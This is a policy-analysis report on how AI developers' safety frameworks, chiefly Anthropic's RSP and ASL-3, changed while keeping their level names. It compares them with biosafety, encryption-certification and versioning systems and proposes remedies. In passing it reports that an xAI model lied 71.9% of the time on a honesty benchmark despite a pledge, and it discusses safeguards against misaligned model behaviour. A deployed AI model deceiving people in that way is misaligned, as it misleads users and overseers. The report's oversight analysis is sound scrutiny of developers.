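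Anthropic uses a different name for the levels in the FCF, calling them tiers. One entry in the FCF's changelog refers to the threshold for automated AI research as "Sabotage and Loss of Control Tier 2 (Automated R&D)", and no entry mentions an ASL. A journalist who follows the legal notices would see a change to Tier 2 but would need to know Anthropic's documents well to connect it with the RSP. OpenAI also uses different names, with "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework and "Tier 3" in its legal document.

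### Changes to the compliance framework in 2026

The FCF's changelog shows how Anthropic has disclosed changes since California's law took effect. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog in full. Anthropic issued version 1.1 on 2 March, version 1.2 on 8 June and version 2 on 24 July 2026. Each entry has a version number, a date and a brief reason, so Anthropic discloses more than California requires and roughly follows the format of the European code.

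In version 1.1 of the FCF, six days after the rewritten RSP took effect, Anthropic revised the tiers in all four risk categories. It explained in one sentence that it wanted them to better match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments." Readers cannot tell from this whether any tier became easier or harder to reach. California's law does not clearly require a better explanation, but it is hard to see how one sentence could usefully justify changes to four categories.

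Later revisions followed changes to the RSP, with a delay.

| Threshold | Changed in the RSP | Changed in the FCF | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research, first revision | 2 April | 8 June | 67 days |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 26 May | 8 June | 13 days |
| Automated AI research, second revision | 8 July | 24 July | 16 days |

The delays alone do not break the 30-day rule, because the 30 days start when the developer changes its legal framework. But they mean the two documents probably had different thresholds for weeks. For example, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, the RSP already had the new weapons threshold, but the FCF did not change until eleven days later.

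Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. Anthropic applied the new RSP threshold in the Opus 4.8 card. If the FCF still contained wording like the old threshold's, the law also required a summary of an assessment against that wording. Anthropic may therefore have been legally required to publish an answer to Mowshowitz's question about whether Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold. Its finding that the model was no more advanced than Claude Mythos Preview may have been enough to meet this requirement.

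Anthropic revised the weapons threshold in the FCF on 8 June, the day before it released Claude Mythos 5. California's law allows a change this close to a release, and would have let Anthropic wait until 8 July to publish its reasons.

Outsiders can't easily check how the FCF's thresholds changed. *Silent Revision* reports that versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 were no longer available on the portal that hosts the document, and treats their withdrawal as a separate pattern of disclosure. The changelog therefore describes differences from versions that readers can't find there but need in order to apply the weakening test.

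The voluntary policy, the RSP, has a much better public archive than the document with legal force. METR's *Published company policies* links all nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 to 3.4. Anthropic promises to keep only the current RSP on its website, although it promises to keep past versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap available. The law does not require a better archive for the document with legal force.

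The missing versions also make it hard to tell when Anthropic added one of the FCF's risk categories. In July 2026, Anthropic listed harmful manipulation among the risks the document covers, but its December announcement did not mention that category. The changelog already refers to four categories in March and does not record the addition of one. Without the original text, readers can't tell whether the first version included manipulation and the announcement left it out, or whether Anthropic added it in version 1.1 as part of the general revision.

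Under California's law, a developer that drops an important part of the framework the law requires must publish the new text and a reason within 30 days. The reason can be a single sentence, and the duty doesn't cover promises that appear only in the developer's voluntary policy. Anthropic's claim, when it announced the FCF, that the law ensures developers' safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later" is therefore partly true.

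From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General must issue yearly reports with anonymous, aggregated information about safety incidents and reports from employees. The law does not require either office to list the frameworks that developers changed or compare the old wording with the new.

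## Whether keeping the names hid the changes

Developers published almost all of the changes described so far, so in one sense the changes weren't hidden. But most people see only a safety level's name in an announcement or a news story, so they can miss a change in what it requires. Missing the change matters more if they were relying on what the name used to mean.

### Six revisions compared

The table puts the main revisions in order of date. The last two columns count from the day each revision took effect.

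| Revision | Direction | Advance notice | Developer's own description | Redline | First known criticism | First decision under the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Mixed, with several weakenings | None known | "More flexible and nuanced" | No | 1 day | 219 days for ASL-3 (Claude Opus 4) |
| RSP 2.1, March 2025 (ASL-4 promise) | Mixed | None known | "Minor updates" | None listed | 52 days or less | 52 days (Claude Opus 4) |
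| OpenAI's version 2, April 2025 | Mixed | None known | An update with stronger requirements | None known | 3 days | About 3 months for High (ChatGPT Agent) |
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 (insiders) | Weaker | None known | "Minor revision" | Yes | 9 days | 8 days (Claude Opus 4) |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Weaker for future levels | Private previews | "Comprehensive rewrite" | No | Within days | Same day (first Risk Report) |
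| RSP 3.3, May 2026 (novel weapons) | Mixed | None known | A revision, later a clarification | Yes | 2 to 5 days | 2 days (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Critics responded quickly to the big rewrites. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose site AI Lab Watch follows developers' safety policies, published his reactions to RSP 2.0 the day after it took effect. He responded to OpenAI's version 2 after three days, calling it clearly better than the old framework but "totally inadequate". In both cases, months passed before the developer released a model under the rewritten ASL-3 or High.

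For the three smaller edits, the earliest criticism with a known date came too late to affect the decision. Greenblatt thought such late changes defeated much of the purpose of a published policy, which is to let people comment in advance and press for something better. Anthropic's own rule allows these changes, because the company may publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and they are not a random sample, since they are known partly because someone complained about them. A small edit that came months before any decision, or that nobody minded, is less likely to be noticed. Version 3.2 of the RSP, for instance, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external reviews, which is not the kind of change critics look for.

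### How visible the published changes were

The changelog on Anthropic's update page left out some changes, including the withdrawal of the company's promise to write tests one level ahead. Even someone who found the right entry might not understand it. Stein-Perlman quoted the passage in full and added that the last sentence, in which Anthropic explained what would replace the promise, confused him.

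OpenAI's April 2025 changelog was less reliable because it left out important changes to the Critical level. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator of AI safety material, also reports that OpenAI removed a provision without noting it in the changelog, but this is a secondary source and weak evidence by itself. Readers have to compare the two documents line by line to find such changes.

A redline makes that comparison easy when the edit is small. It would have been less useful for Anthropic's two rewrites, since almost every line would have been marked.

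Anthropic handled its changes to the RSP much better than an unannounced edit it seems to have made outside its safety framework. In early 2025, it deleted from its website several commitments that it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, including pledges to share information on managing AI risks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the company appears to have given no notice. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark later said Anthropic still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

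### What a reader could learn from the name

Someone who knew only the name "ASL-3" would not have learned of these changes. Longterm Wiki's entry summarising Anthropic's announcement of 22 May 2025 describes the ASL-3 security standard as protection against the theft of model weights by sophisticated non-state attackers. It does not mention that the standard had just stopped covering threats from engineers with access to the weights. Six other pages on the site cite this entry.

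The summary is about as accurate as one sentence can be, and few people would expect it to cover a footnote on insiders. Small changes to a named standard are hard to see from outside because a short description that fitted the old text usually still sounds right after the edit.

The policy's name has the same problem. In version 2.2, Anthropic introduced the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, it introduces the RSP as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The policy was always voluntary, but a reader who remembers only the first description will expect much more from it than Anthropic now promises.

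The change in RSP 3.0 was widely reported, even though the name stayed the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had dropped a core safety commitment, and described this as part of a trend among developers as profit incentives grow. GovAI published a detailed comparison. Anyone who followed the subject even casually could have heard that the policy was weaker in this respect.

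### Whether anyone relied on the old meaning

Help Net Security listed persuasion as a risk area in OpenAI's framework long after OpenAI had removed it. This is the clearest mistake caused by outdated text, but it is minor, and there is no sign that anyone made a decision because of it.

A more serious misunderstanding arose among the people working to meet ASL-3, who used that name for two different goals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on RSP 3.0, has written that they disagreed about what the security standard was for. Some believed that Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others believed that it did not need to stop sophisticated insiders.

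Karnofsky considers the harder goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks the company would probably meet the easier one even without its limits on outgoing data, which were one of its main security projects. In its changelog, Anthropic justified the May 2025 footnote by arguing that protection against these insiders was unnecessary. Karnofsky's account suggests that it was also infeasible. He doesn't say this was why Anthropic made the edit, but his account makes Greenblatt's suspicion about the timing more plausible.

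The confusion may have done some good. If some staff believed in the harder goal, that could help explain why Anthropic built more than the easier goal required. But the confusion also meant that nobody could tell from the name what the company was trying to achieve.

The November 2025 exchange about cloud providers is the best public example of two parties using the name differently. Habryka took Jason Clinton's assurance about "ASL-3 protections" to mean that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not extract Claude's weights even with the support of a senior executive, and asked whether that was right. Clinton's answer, based on the May update, showed that the assurance covered much less.

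Habryka, however, had read the current version, 2.2, and quoted its footnote in his post. He was misled by the undefined word "insider", which could cause the same trouble in a policy that never changed. He said he had discussed the point with 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and put the chance that a neutral judge would agree with his reading at about 75%. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, but wasn't confident about it either. If well-informed readers of the current text disagree this much, people who have only the name can hardly know what the level requires.

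There is better evidence that people relied on the old RSP as a whole. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had never told them the commitments depended on other companies adopting similar ones. At most, the employees had said the company would revise the policy as it learned more. The reader had expected the rules to improve over time, but the revised policy dropped the central promise.

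These few examples involve journalists, specialists and Anthropic's own staff, and they can't show how common such misunderstandings are. They are also weak evidence about lawmakers and regulators, whose reliance would matter most. Brittney Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major US developers promised governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that they would maintain and follow their safety frameworks. Later laws also left most of the substance of these frameworks to the companies. A government that accepts such an arrangement depends less on the meaning of ASL-3 than on the general expectation that a company's framework will stay about as demanding as it was, which keeping the framework's name does not guarantee.

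### What independent trackers caught

Several groups watch for changes that developers don't announce clearly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them on a site called Watchtower. The group noticed within about a week that the Biden-era commitments had been deleted. Gallagher also describes the group's findings on Anthropic's separate compliance framework and on RSP 3.0.

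But the other cases in her article concern developers that left the text unchanged and disputed what it required. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is the closest to the problem of names. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

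The name "High" was a poor guide to what the level required, whether the critics or OpenAI are right. If the critics are right, OpenAI weakened the level without changing its wording, so no changelog or redline would have recorded the change. Many readers had misunderstood the level for ten months if OpenAI is right.

The remaining cases are similar. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had done additional ones. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time.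 xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

Other trackers cover more in less detail. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the developers' frameworks with dates of publication and last update, so readers can tell that the text under a familiar name may have changed. ConductAtlas (2026) automatically compares the sentences on companies' policy pages, including OpenAI's page of safety standards, and rates the importance of each change. It offers the full side-by-side comparison through its monitoring service.

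Automatic comparison would catch an edit that a changelog leaves out, but most edits are trivial. In the same week of May 2026, for example, ConductAtlas logged the removal of a short phrase from the header of OpenAI's business terms. The insider footnote was also a short edit, and its importance depends on how many employees have access to the weights, which comparing the text can't show.

The main objections to the rewordings came from a few people who read the documents closely. Greenblatt wrote that such criticism was burdensome and time-consuming for him, and that he had therefore not published some of his concerns about AI companies. He thought the same was probably true of others. So the lack of a public complaint about an edit is weak evidence that the edit was harmless.

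Another person who tracks these policies warned that a "wall of shame" would discourage companies from making specific promises. The vaguest framework would give trackers the least to report, even though, in this person's view, a company that makes several promises and breaks some is often better than one that makes none.

### The case for letting a named level change

Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of these policies, starts his defence of revision from their purpose. He says they were meant to push companies to build protections urgently, test practices that regulation could later adopt, and create more agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by a single company was not one of the main hopes. METR's original description allowed a developer to continue despite the danger if others were racing ahead, as long as it openly said it was doing so.

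In his view, the first aim needed only a public standard that a company would be embarrassed to miss, not ironclad commitments. Anthropic similarly says it hoped the RSP would make the company treat important safeguards as requirements for launching new models.

Karnofsky offers Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks as evidence that this worked. Researchers had to develop classifiers, engineers had to build them into the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, but they had a reason to cooperate because ASL-3 was a declared company goal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP. He was closely involved, so his account is informed but not independent. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

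Rigid commitments had drawbacks too. Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from dull, general improvements in security. The goals for ASL-4 were too far out of reach to give people anything practical to work towards. As he sees it, a good target is ambitious but achievable, and the early policies were instead based on what would make the risk low in theory. He would rather people judged each revision on its merits than assumed that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

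Someone who replied to Greenblatt in May 2025 argued that if nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company will learn most about it just before it has to act, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. On this view, voluntary policies are useful mainly because they show what a company currently thinks. The same person admitted that outsiders can't easily tell an honest conclusion from a convenient one.

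The opposing view is that people still trust a name like ASL-3 because of what it used to require. They had learned that Anthropic had a demanding standard for dangerous models, so when the company announced that it had met ASL-3, they gave it credit for the standard they remembered. One participant in the debate about the dropped ASL-4 promise thought the change was small compared with what other developers had done, but saw a larger problem in that commitments a company can change aren't worth very much.

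That last claim is too strong. If a company can change a promise only openly and with some effort, the promise still makes it harder to do the convenient thing. Karnofsky points out that he began pushing for RSP 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. But Anthropic changed the insider footnote during that year, and published four further versions within five months of the rewrite. Changing a sentence in the policy was evidently much easier than changing the whole policy.

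### Whether embarrassment works when the standard can move

Karnofsky is right that a commitment can be useful without being ironclad. But the mechanism he describes depends on people noticing when a company falls short. A company about to miss a standard can instead lower it, and if the standard keeps its name and few people notice the change, the company avoids most of the embarrassment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting a requirement would take a company 10 units of effort, and that openly missing it would bring embarrassment as bad as 20 units of effort. Lowering the requirement would bring the same embarrassment, but only if people noticed. If the chance of that is 30%, the expected embarrassment is 6 units, so the company does better to lower the requirement. If the chance is 80%, the expected embarrassment is 16 units, so the company does better to build the protection,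 even though the requirement is just as easy to revise.

Karnofsky expects most of the pressure to meet safety goals to come from inside a company, from leaders annoyed at missing them and employees who take the policy seriously. These people may know about an edit to the policy that outsiders miss. But internal pressure also requires a shared understanding of the goal, and he says the people working towards ASL-3 security did not have one.

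Karnofsky's best example of healthy pressure comes from Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 safeguards. After it was published, people who wanted to alter the classifiers or grant exemptions were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk without forbidding them. The reminder worked because the change would be visible and someone would have to defend it. Calling an edit a "minor revision" weakens that pressure by giving readers a reason not to examine it.

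He also writes that Anthropic didn't wait longer to replace the old RSP because a change at the last possible moment could send a much worse signal to other developers than a principled revision. RSP 3.0 meets this standard fairly well, because Anthropic announced it as a rewrite and gave its reasons, but the change to the insider footnote doesn't, because Anthropic made it just before announcing its first model under ASL-3.

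## How a safety level could carry its version

The biosafety levels on which Anthropic loosely modelled its ASLs have also changed while keeping their names, as have the security levels for encryption equipment, the letters on European energy labels and many software packages. Each system has its own way of showing which rules a label refers to.

### Biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) define Biosafety Levels 1 to 4 (BSL-1 to BSL-4) in a manual first published in 1984. New editions change what the levels require but keep their names. According to UIW's *BioSafety lvl 2 Laboratory and Guidelines*, a university guide to the 2007 fifth edition, that edition began requiring BSL-2 laboratories to have a dedicated safety manual and their staff to demonstrate proficiency before starting work. UIW's companion guide, *BSL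 1*, adds that even BSL-1 laboratories had to disinfect surfaces whenever they finished work. Previously, only BSL-2 laboratories had to disinfect surfaces routinely, and only once a day.

The sixth edition extended the safety manual requirement to BSL-1 and added rules on long hair and needles, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). A laboratory that had met BSL-1 could therefore fall short of it without changing anything.

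A laboratory that met the old rules can truthfully say that it met BSL-1 under the fifth edition of the manual. If it says only "BSL-1", nobody can tell which edition it means. The manual is advisory, so the laboratory has no certificate under it that could expire. However, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* recognises that some people treat the manual as regulation.

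The edition can matter when other rules cite the manual. Under the federal regulations on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, published in the eCFR, laboratories should consider the manual when they write a biosafety plan. The regulations cite it by title without an edition number, so the reference never goes out of date, but its meaning can change without any edit to the regulations. They limit this risk by also requiring that the laboratory's procedures be sufficient to contain the pathogen.

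Related documents can also become inconsistent. The manual's sixth edition appeared in 2020, but NIH didn't revise its separate research guidelines to match the manual's risk classification of two viruses, West Nile and Saint Louis encephalitis, until 2024. UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024) describes harmonising the two documents as one purpose of the revision. Anthropic's RSP and its legal compliance framework had a similar mismatch in 2026, but it lasted weeks rather than years.

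Laboratories have also invented a level, BSL-2+, for work that seems too risky for BSL-2 but does not need a full BSL-3 laboratory. Boston University's *Enhanced Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2+) Guidance* requires double gloves, respirators and negative airflow, among other things. Dartmouth's *Biosafety Level Determination Guidelines* (2022) gives its own definition and makes BSL-2+ the highest level the university permits. The manual lists only four levels, and the enhanced ones vary between laboratories, as Lab Manager's *Do You Know All the Biosafety Levels?* points out. MassBio's *BSL-2+* (2025), which a safety consultancy wrote, reports that institutions still struggle to decide which BSL-3 practices to include. An outsider can tell from the plus sign that a laboratory does more than BSL-2 requires, but not which extra practices it follows.

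### Certificates for encryption modules

US federal agencies use a standard called FIPS 140 for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts their data. Its four security levels have kept the same names across versions, and a suffix on the standard's name shows the version. "Level 3" is therefore incomplete without the version, FIPS 140-2 or FIPS 140-3.

An independent laboratory tests the module, and the US standards agency NIST reviews the result with its Canadian partner, so a manufacturer cannot award itself a level. The certificate applies to a particular version of the product and of the standard. NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask for a signed letter with the certificate number and check it against the public entry.

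Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a certificate normally stays on the Active list for five years, and then NIST moves it to the Historical list. The holder can still say that the module passed the old standard. Agencies can keep using the module in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not include it in new ones. If NIST revokes a certificate, the holder may no longer cite it as evidence of compliance, and agencies may not use the module.

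The Historical list gives an old label a status between valid and void. AI safety levels have no such status. When Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it had no established way to say that a set of safeguards met the old version but had not been judged under the new one, or the reverse.

NIST also gave people seven and a half years to move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3, although the new standard contained few major technical changes. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the government approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and NIST began accepting modules for it in September 2020. NIST stopped taking new modules under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022 and set September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates to the Historical list.

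Even specialists have misunderstood the lists. When NIST introduced its five-year limit in 2017, it moved every certificate under the original FIPS 140-1 to the Historical list, as its *2016-2014 Notices* had announced. *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance* (Potter, 2017) covered the change on the blog of a company that sells encryption modules. A week later, the blog added a note explaining that NIST had not revoked these certificates. On each Historical certificate, NIST now warns agencies not to include the module in new purchases and tells them to assess the risk of continuing to use it.

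Expiry can also be disruptive. *FedRAMP® CSPs Face a New Challenge Meeting FIPS Compliance*, by Coalfire, says that many certificates lapsed on 30 June 2022, leaving some cloud companies out of compliance with federal requirements. Coalfire advises companies on compliance, so it has an interest in the problem. NIST had more than 1,000 active certificates in April 2026. In mid-November, after the cut-off for FIPS 140-2, its search page showed 754, even though NIST had issued many new ones since April.

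The most serious weakness is that the certified version of a program can be less safe than a newer, uncertified one. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers read private keys from systems running the widely used OpenSSL software. A company that installed the repair immediately would no longer be running the exact version on its certificate. NIST offered a way to validate repaired modules quickly, but the company would be running an uncertified version until a laboratory had validated the repair.

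FedRAMP (2025), the government programme that vets cloud services, therefore generally prefers a repaired module without a certificate to a certified one with known flaws. Companies must record the uncertified module, and those that follow this approach must submit major new versions for validation within six months. FedRAMP also forbids companies from using ambiguous terms such as "FIPS compliant" when they describe their status to it. Anthropic's assurance that it had extended "ASL-3 protections" to its cloud providers was similarly ambiguous, as the argument about corporate insiders showed.

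### Energy labels and software versions

The EU changed its energy labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions on 1 March 2021. It had extended the old scale to A+++ as appliances improved, and so many products had reached the top classes that the letters no longer distinguished them well. The new scale runs from A to G and has stricter requirements, so a fridge that had been A+++ could become a C without using any more electricity.

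This was safer than an unannounced change because everyone switched on the same date. Manufacturers supplied both labels for the four months before that, and shops had 14 working days to replace the old ones. The new labels also looked different and carried a QR code linking to a product database. The rules required the EU to leave the A class empty at first, so manufacturers had something to aim for.

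An old sticker is still correct on the old scale, but shops can't use it to sell that model as A+++ today. Reusing the letters caused confusion because an old A and a new A look alike, even though the new one is much harder to earn. Tumble dryers stayed on the old scale until July 2025, so a shop could display an A+++ dryer beside a more advanced washing machine rated C.

Software developers often number their releases with three numbers, following a convention called semantic versioning. A change from version 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 means the maintainers fixed a bug. Version 2.4.0 adds features without breaking other programs that depend on the software, while 3.0.0 may break them. Maintainers must not alter a version once they have published it, so a programmer who tested their work with 2.3.1 can keep relying on it.

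The convention depends on the maintainers' judgement, and they may publish a change as 2.4.0 because they did not realise that other people relied on the old behaviour. Having a version number also doesn't guarantee that the old version stays available. In 2016, a programmer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad from a public repository, and many programs that depended on it could no longer be built. Similarly, the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework refers to versions that are no longer on the portal.

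AI developers can redefine their own safety levels, but an organisation that wants a biosafety, encryption or energy label can't change what the label means. A fridge manufacturer, for example, doesn't decide what counts as an A. Software maintainers are the closest parallel to an AI developer revising its framework, because they change their own products and then classify the change. Their classifications can also be unreliable, since they are judging their own work.

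### Putting the version in the label

AI developers have adopted parts of these systems. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to number and date each version of their framework, and Anthropic promised in RSP 1.0 to note any update in the document before implementing it. The broader options below and the wording of the examples are this report's own, based on applying the four systems to AI levels.

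The simplest option is for developers to name the version whenever they mention a level, as in "ASL-3 under RSP 2.2". This takes almost no effort and prevents a later redefinition from changing what an old summary appears to mean. It would also help with contracts. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic promised that its agreements with distribution partners would bind them to the same or similar safety measures. A contract that required "ASL-3" without a version would leave both sides unsure whether a later edit had changed their duties.

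But the version number belongs to the whole policy, which can change without affecting ASL-3, as it did in version 3.2 of the RSP. A date for the level itself would be more informative. "ASL-3 (May 2025)" would mean that the requirements of ASL-3 last changed in May 2025. Readers could then tell whether two models had met the same standard, though not which of two standards was stricter.

A developer could show the direction of a change by renaming any level it weakens. Semantic versioning is a useful model, but a "breaking" change has to mean one that loosens the rules protecting the public, rather than a stricter rule that a company would find harder to meet.

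Under the weakening test, a safety level needs a new name if some safeguards that used to fail now pass, or if some model that used to need the level no longer does. A change that tightens some requirements and loosens others would also need a new name, because it removes part of the old protection.

Under this rule, ASL-3 would have changed its name in October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. If Anthropic had called the first version ASL-3A, it would now be using ASL-3D. Readers who saw a new letter would know not to assume that the old protections still applied. They could not conclude that each version was weaker overall, since at least the first of these changes was mixed. The developer would have to define each letter publicly, or the letters would be no more useful than the plus sign in BSL-2+.

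### Notice and a freeze

Developers could also publish a change some time before it takes effect. Anthropic promised advance notice in RSP 1.0 but set no minimum period, so an hour would have been enough. Greenblatt complained that late changes defeat much of the purpose of a published policy, which is an argument for a longer notice period.

Public bodies routinely give notice of rule changes and record them. In 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* invited responses to a draft biosafety policy until 19 October and asked whether risk groups or biosafety levels were the better starting point. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) lets companies adopt its new rules from July 2026, makes them mandatory from January 2027 and ends the grace period in June 2027. Each rule has its own changelog, so readers don't have to search the history of the whole document.

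A notice period gives critics a chance to object, but it does not oblige the developer to listen. It should apply only to changes that loosen a requirement, since there is no reason to make a company wait 30 days before it protects its models better.

A developer that planned far enough ahead could give notice and still lower a standard for a particular model. A freeze would prevent this by applying to each model the text in force on the day the developer finds that the model needs the level, or can no longer rule that out. The developer could still strengthen the level's requirements for that model and revise them for later models.

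The difficulty is deciding when the freeze should begin. If it begins with the formal finding, a company has a reason to delay that finding until it has finished editing the policy. A safer rule would start the freeze when the company begins preparing the level's safeguards for a model, if that comes earlier. Anthropic gave no date for its decision to prepare the ASL-3 protections, but it could hardly have built them between 14 and 22 May. A freeze starting at that decision would therefore almost certainly have kept the old footnote in force for Claude Opus 4.

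A freeze also needs an end, or a company might have to maintain several sets of safeguards for years, one for each older model. The yearly re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards under RSP 2.2 would have been a sensible time to move a model to the current text and explain anything it loses.

### Reporting under both texts

When a developer applies a recently changed level, it could state whether its safeguards also meet the previous version, much as European manufacturers supplied both the old and new energy labels for four months. It could say that the safeguards meet the old text, that they do not, or that nobody has assessed them against it. The public could not learn this from a version number.

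The extra work would usually be small because only the changed passage would need a second assessment. For the insider footnote, Anthropic would have had to judge whether its controls mitigated "most insider risk", a phrase that had been in its policy for seven months. It would not have had to reassess filters, jailbreaks or outside hackers.

The same practice would work for capability thresholds. Anthropic could have added one sentence to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on whether the model crossed the old threshold for novel weapons. That sentence would have been harder to write for Claude Mythos 5, and more valuable, because the model came close even to the new threshold.

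Reporting under both texts would be less useful after a complete rewrite such as RSP 3.0, where some old requirements had no direct successor. A table that matches each old requirement to its replacement, or marks it as dropped, would help readers more.

An outside party could also classify each change as weaker, stronger, mixed or a clarification. This would address the main weakness of software versioning, which is that maintainers classify their own changes. The reviewer would not need the power to block a change. It would publish a short classification beside the developer's own description so that readers could compare the two.

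METR, which already archives these policies, could plausibly do this, as could the EU's AI Office for developers that follow the Code. It would take much less work than a safety audit because it mostly involves comparing two texts, but the reviewer would still need some inside information. For the insider footnote, the reviewer would need to know roughly how many people have access to the weights or can request it, but could publish a range instead of the exact number. Even knowing whether the number was "under 200" or "over 1,000" would have settled much of the later disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky.

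The reviewer would have to be independent enough to call a company's new text weaker, even though the company may be paying the reviewer or giving it access to models. A fixed definition such as the weakening test would help, because the reviewer could point to an arrangement that meets the new text but not the old one, without accusing anyone of bad faith.

### The insider footnote under each option

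The table applies the options to the change from RSP 2.1 to RSP 2.2. It assumes 30 days' notice and a freeze that began before 14 May. The quoted labels and statements outside the first row are hypothetical.

| Option | What the public reads on 14 May 2025 | What the public reads on 22 May 2025 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | A "minor revision", with a changelog and redline | Claude Opus 4 is released under ASL-3 | Whether the safeguards met the old footnote |
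| Version in the label | The same notice | "ASL-3 (May 2025)" | Whether the change made ASL-3 stricter or weaker |
| New name | "ASL-3C replaces ASL-3B and excludes insiders with access" | Claude Opus 4 is released under ASL-3C | Whether the safeguards met ASL-3B |
| Advance notice | The new footnote is a proposal and will apply from 13 June | The release uses the old footnote, or Anthropic delays it | How many people the proposal excludes |
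| Freeze | The new footnote applies only to later models | The release uses the old footnote, or Anthropic delays it | How many people the new footnote excludes |
| Both texts | The same notice | "Meets the new footnote", plus an answer about the old one | How many people the new footnote excludes |
| Outside classification | "Weaker", beside Anthropic's "minor revision" | ASL-3, with a link to the classification | Whether the safeguards met the old footnote |

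Only the notice rule and the freeze could have changed which requirement applied on 22 May. Under either one, Anthropic would have had to show that its controls mitigated most insider risk, use interim measures that gave the same assurance, or postpone the release. It might easily have shown that its controls were sufficient, since two-party control already made it harder for a single engineer to copy the weights. Under the notice rule, it could also have avoided a delay by publishing the proposal by 22 April.

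The other options would have changed only what people knew. A dated label might have led a reporter to ask what had happened to ASL-3 that month, and a new name almost certainly would have. A statement under both texts would have answered Greenblatt's most serious question on release day, without requiring Anthropic to keep a standard it considered unnecessary.

### Labels, secrets and disputes

A new name for every weakening could produce more names than readers can follow. By the classifications in this reference, seven of Anthropic's eight revisions, all except version 3.2, loosened at least one requirement. If the rule applied to the whole policy, the RSP would have reached version 8 by July 2026, and readers would soon stop paying attention to the number. ASL-3 alone would have had three new names in that period, which seems manageable, though readers would still need a table to know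 what each letter meant. For a developer that revises its levels even more often, dates would be better than names.

Security is a better reason for caution. If Anthropic had announced that its safeguards failed the old footnote, a dishonest engineer would have learned that the company lacked confidence in its controls against people like them. But such engineers could already see from the new footnote that the ASL-3 standard no longer covered them. The announcement would have added some information for a thief and much more for everyone else. If disclosing whether safeguards meet the old requirement would expose a gap, the developer could tell an outside reviewer immediately and publish the answer once the gap is closed. Version labels, new names and notice periods reveal nothing about the controls.

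Developers and critics would also argue about which changes are minor. Much of this argument comes from using one word for both the direction of a change and its importance. Anthropic could have called the insider edit "weaker, but minor in our view", so that people could dispute its importance without having to work out its direction. If the parties disagreed about whether an edit was a clarification, the developer could name one example that both versions treat alike and one that they treat differently. If it could find no example of the second kind, it would have a good case for calling the edit a clarification.

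A version number would not capture every change in meaning, because a developer can reinterpret a rule without editing it. Critics say OpenAI did this when it applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex. The CDC partly addresses this problem by posting letters of clarification beside the biosafety manual, such as one on service animals in laboratories, so that its interpretations are public even though the edition stays the same. AI developers could publish dated interpretations alongside their policies, but this would work only if they did so before an outsider accused them of a breach.

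### Slower corrections

The history of FIPS 140 suggests that strict versioning can be dangerous when the old text is wrong. An AI developer might discover that a required filter can be exploited, or that a listed security tool has a serious flaw. Removing either one would at least partly count as loosening the requirement, so a 30-day notice or a freeze would keep a harmful rule in place.

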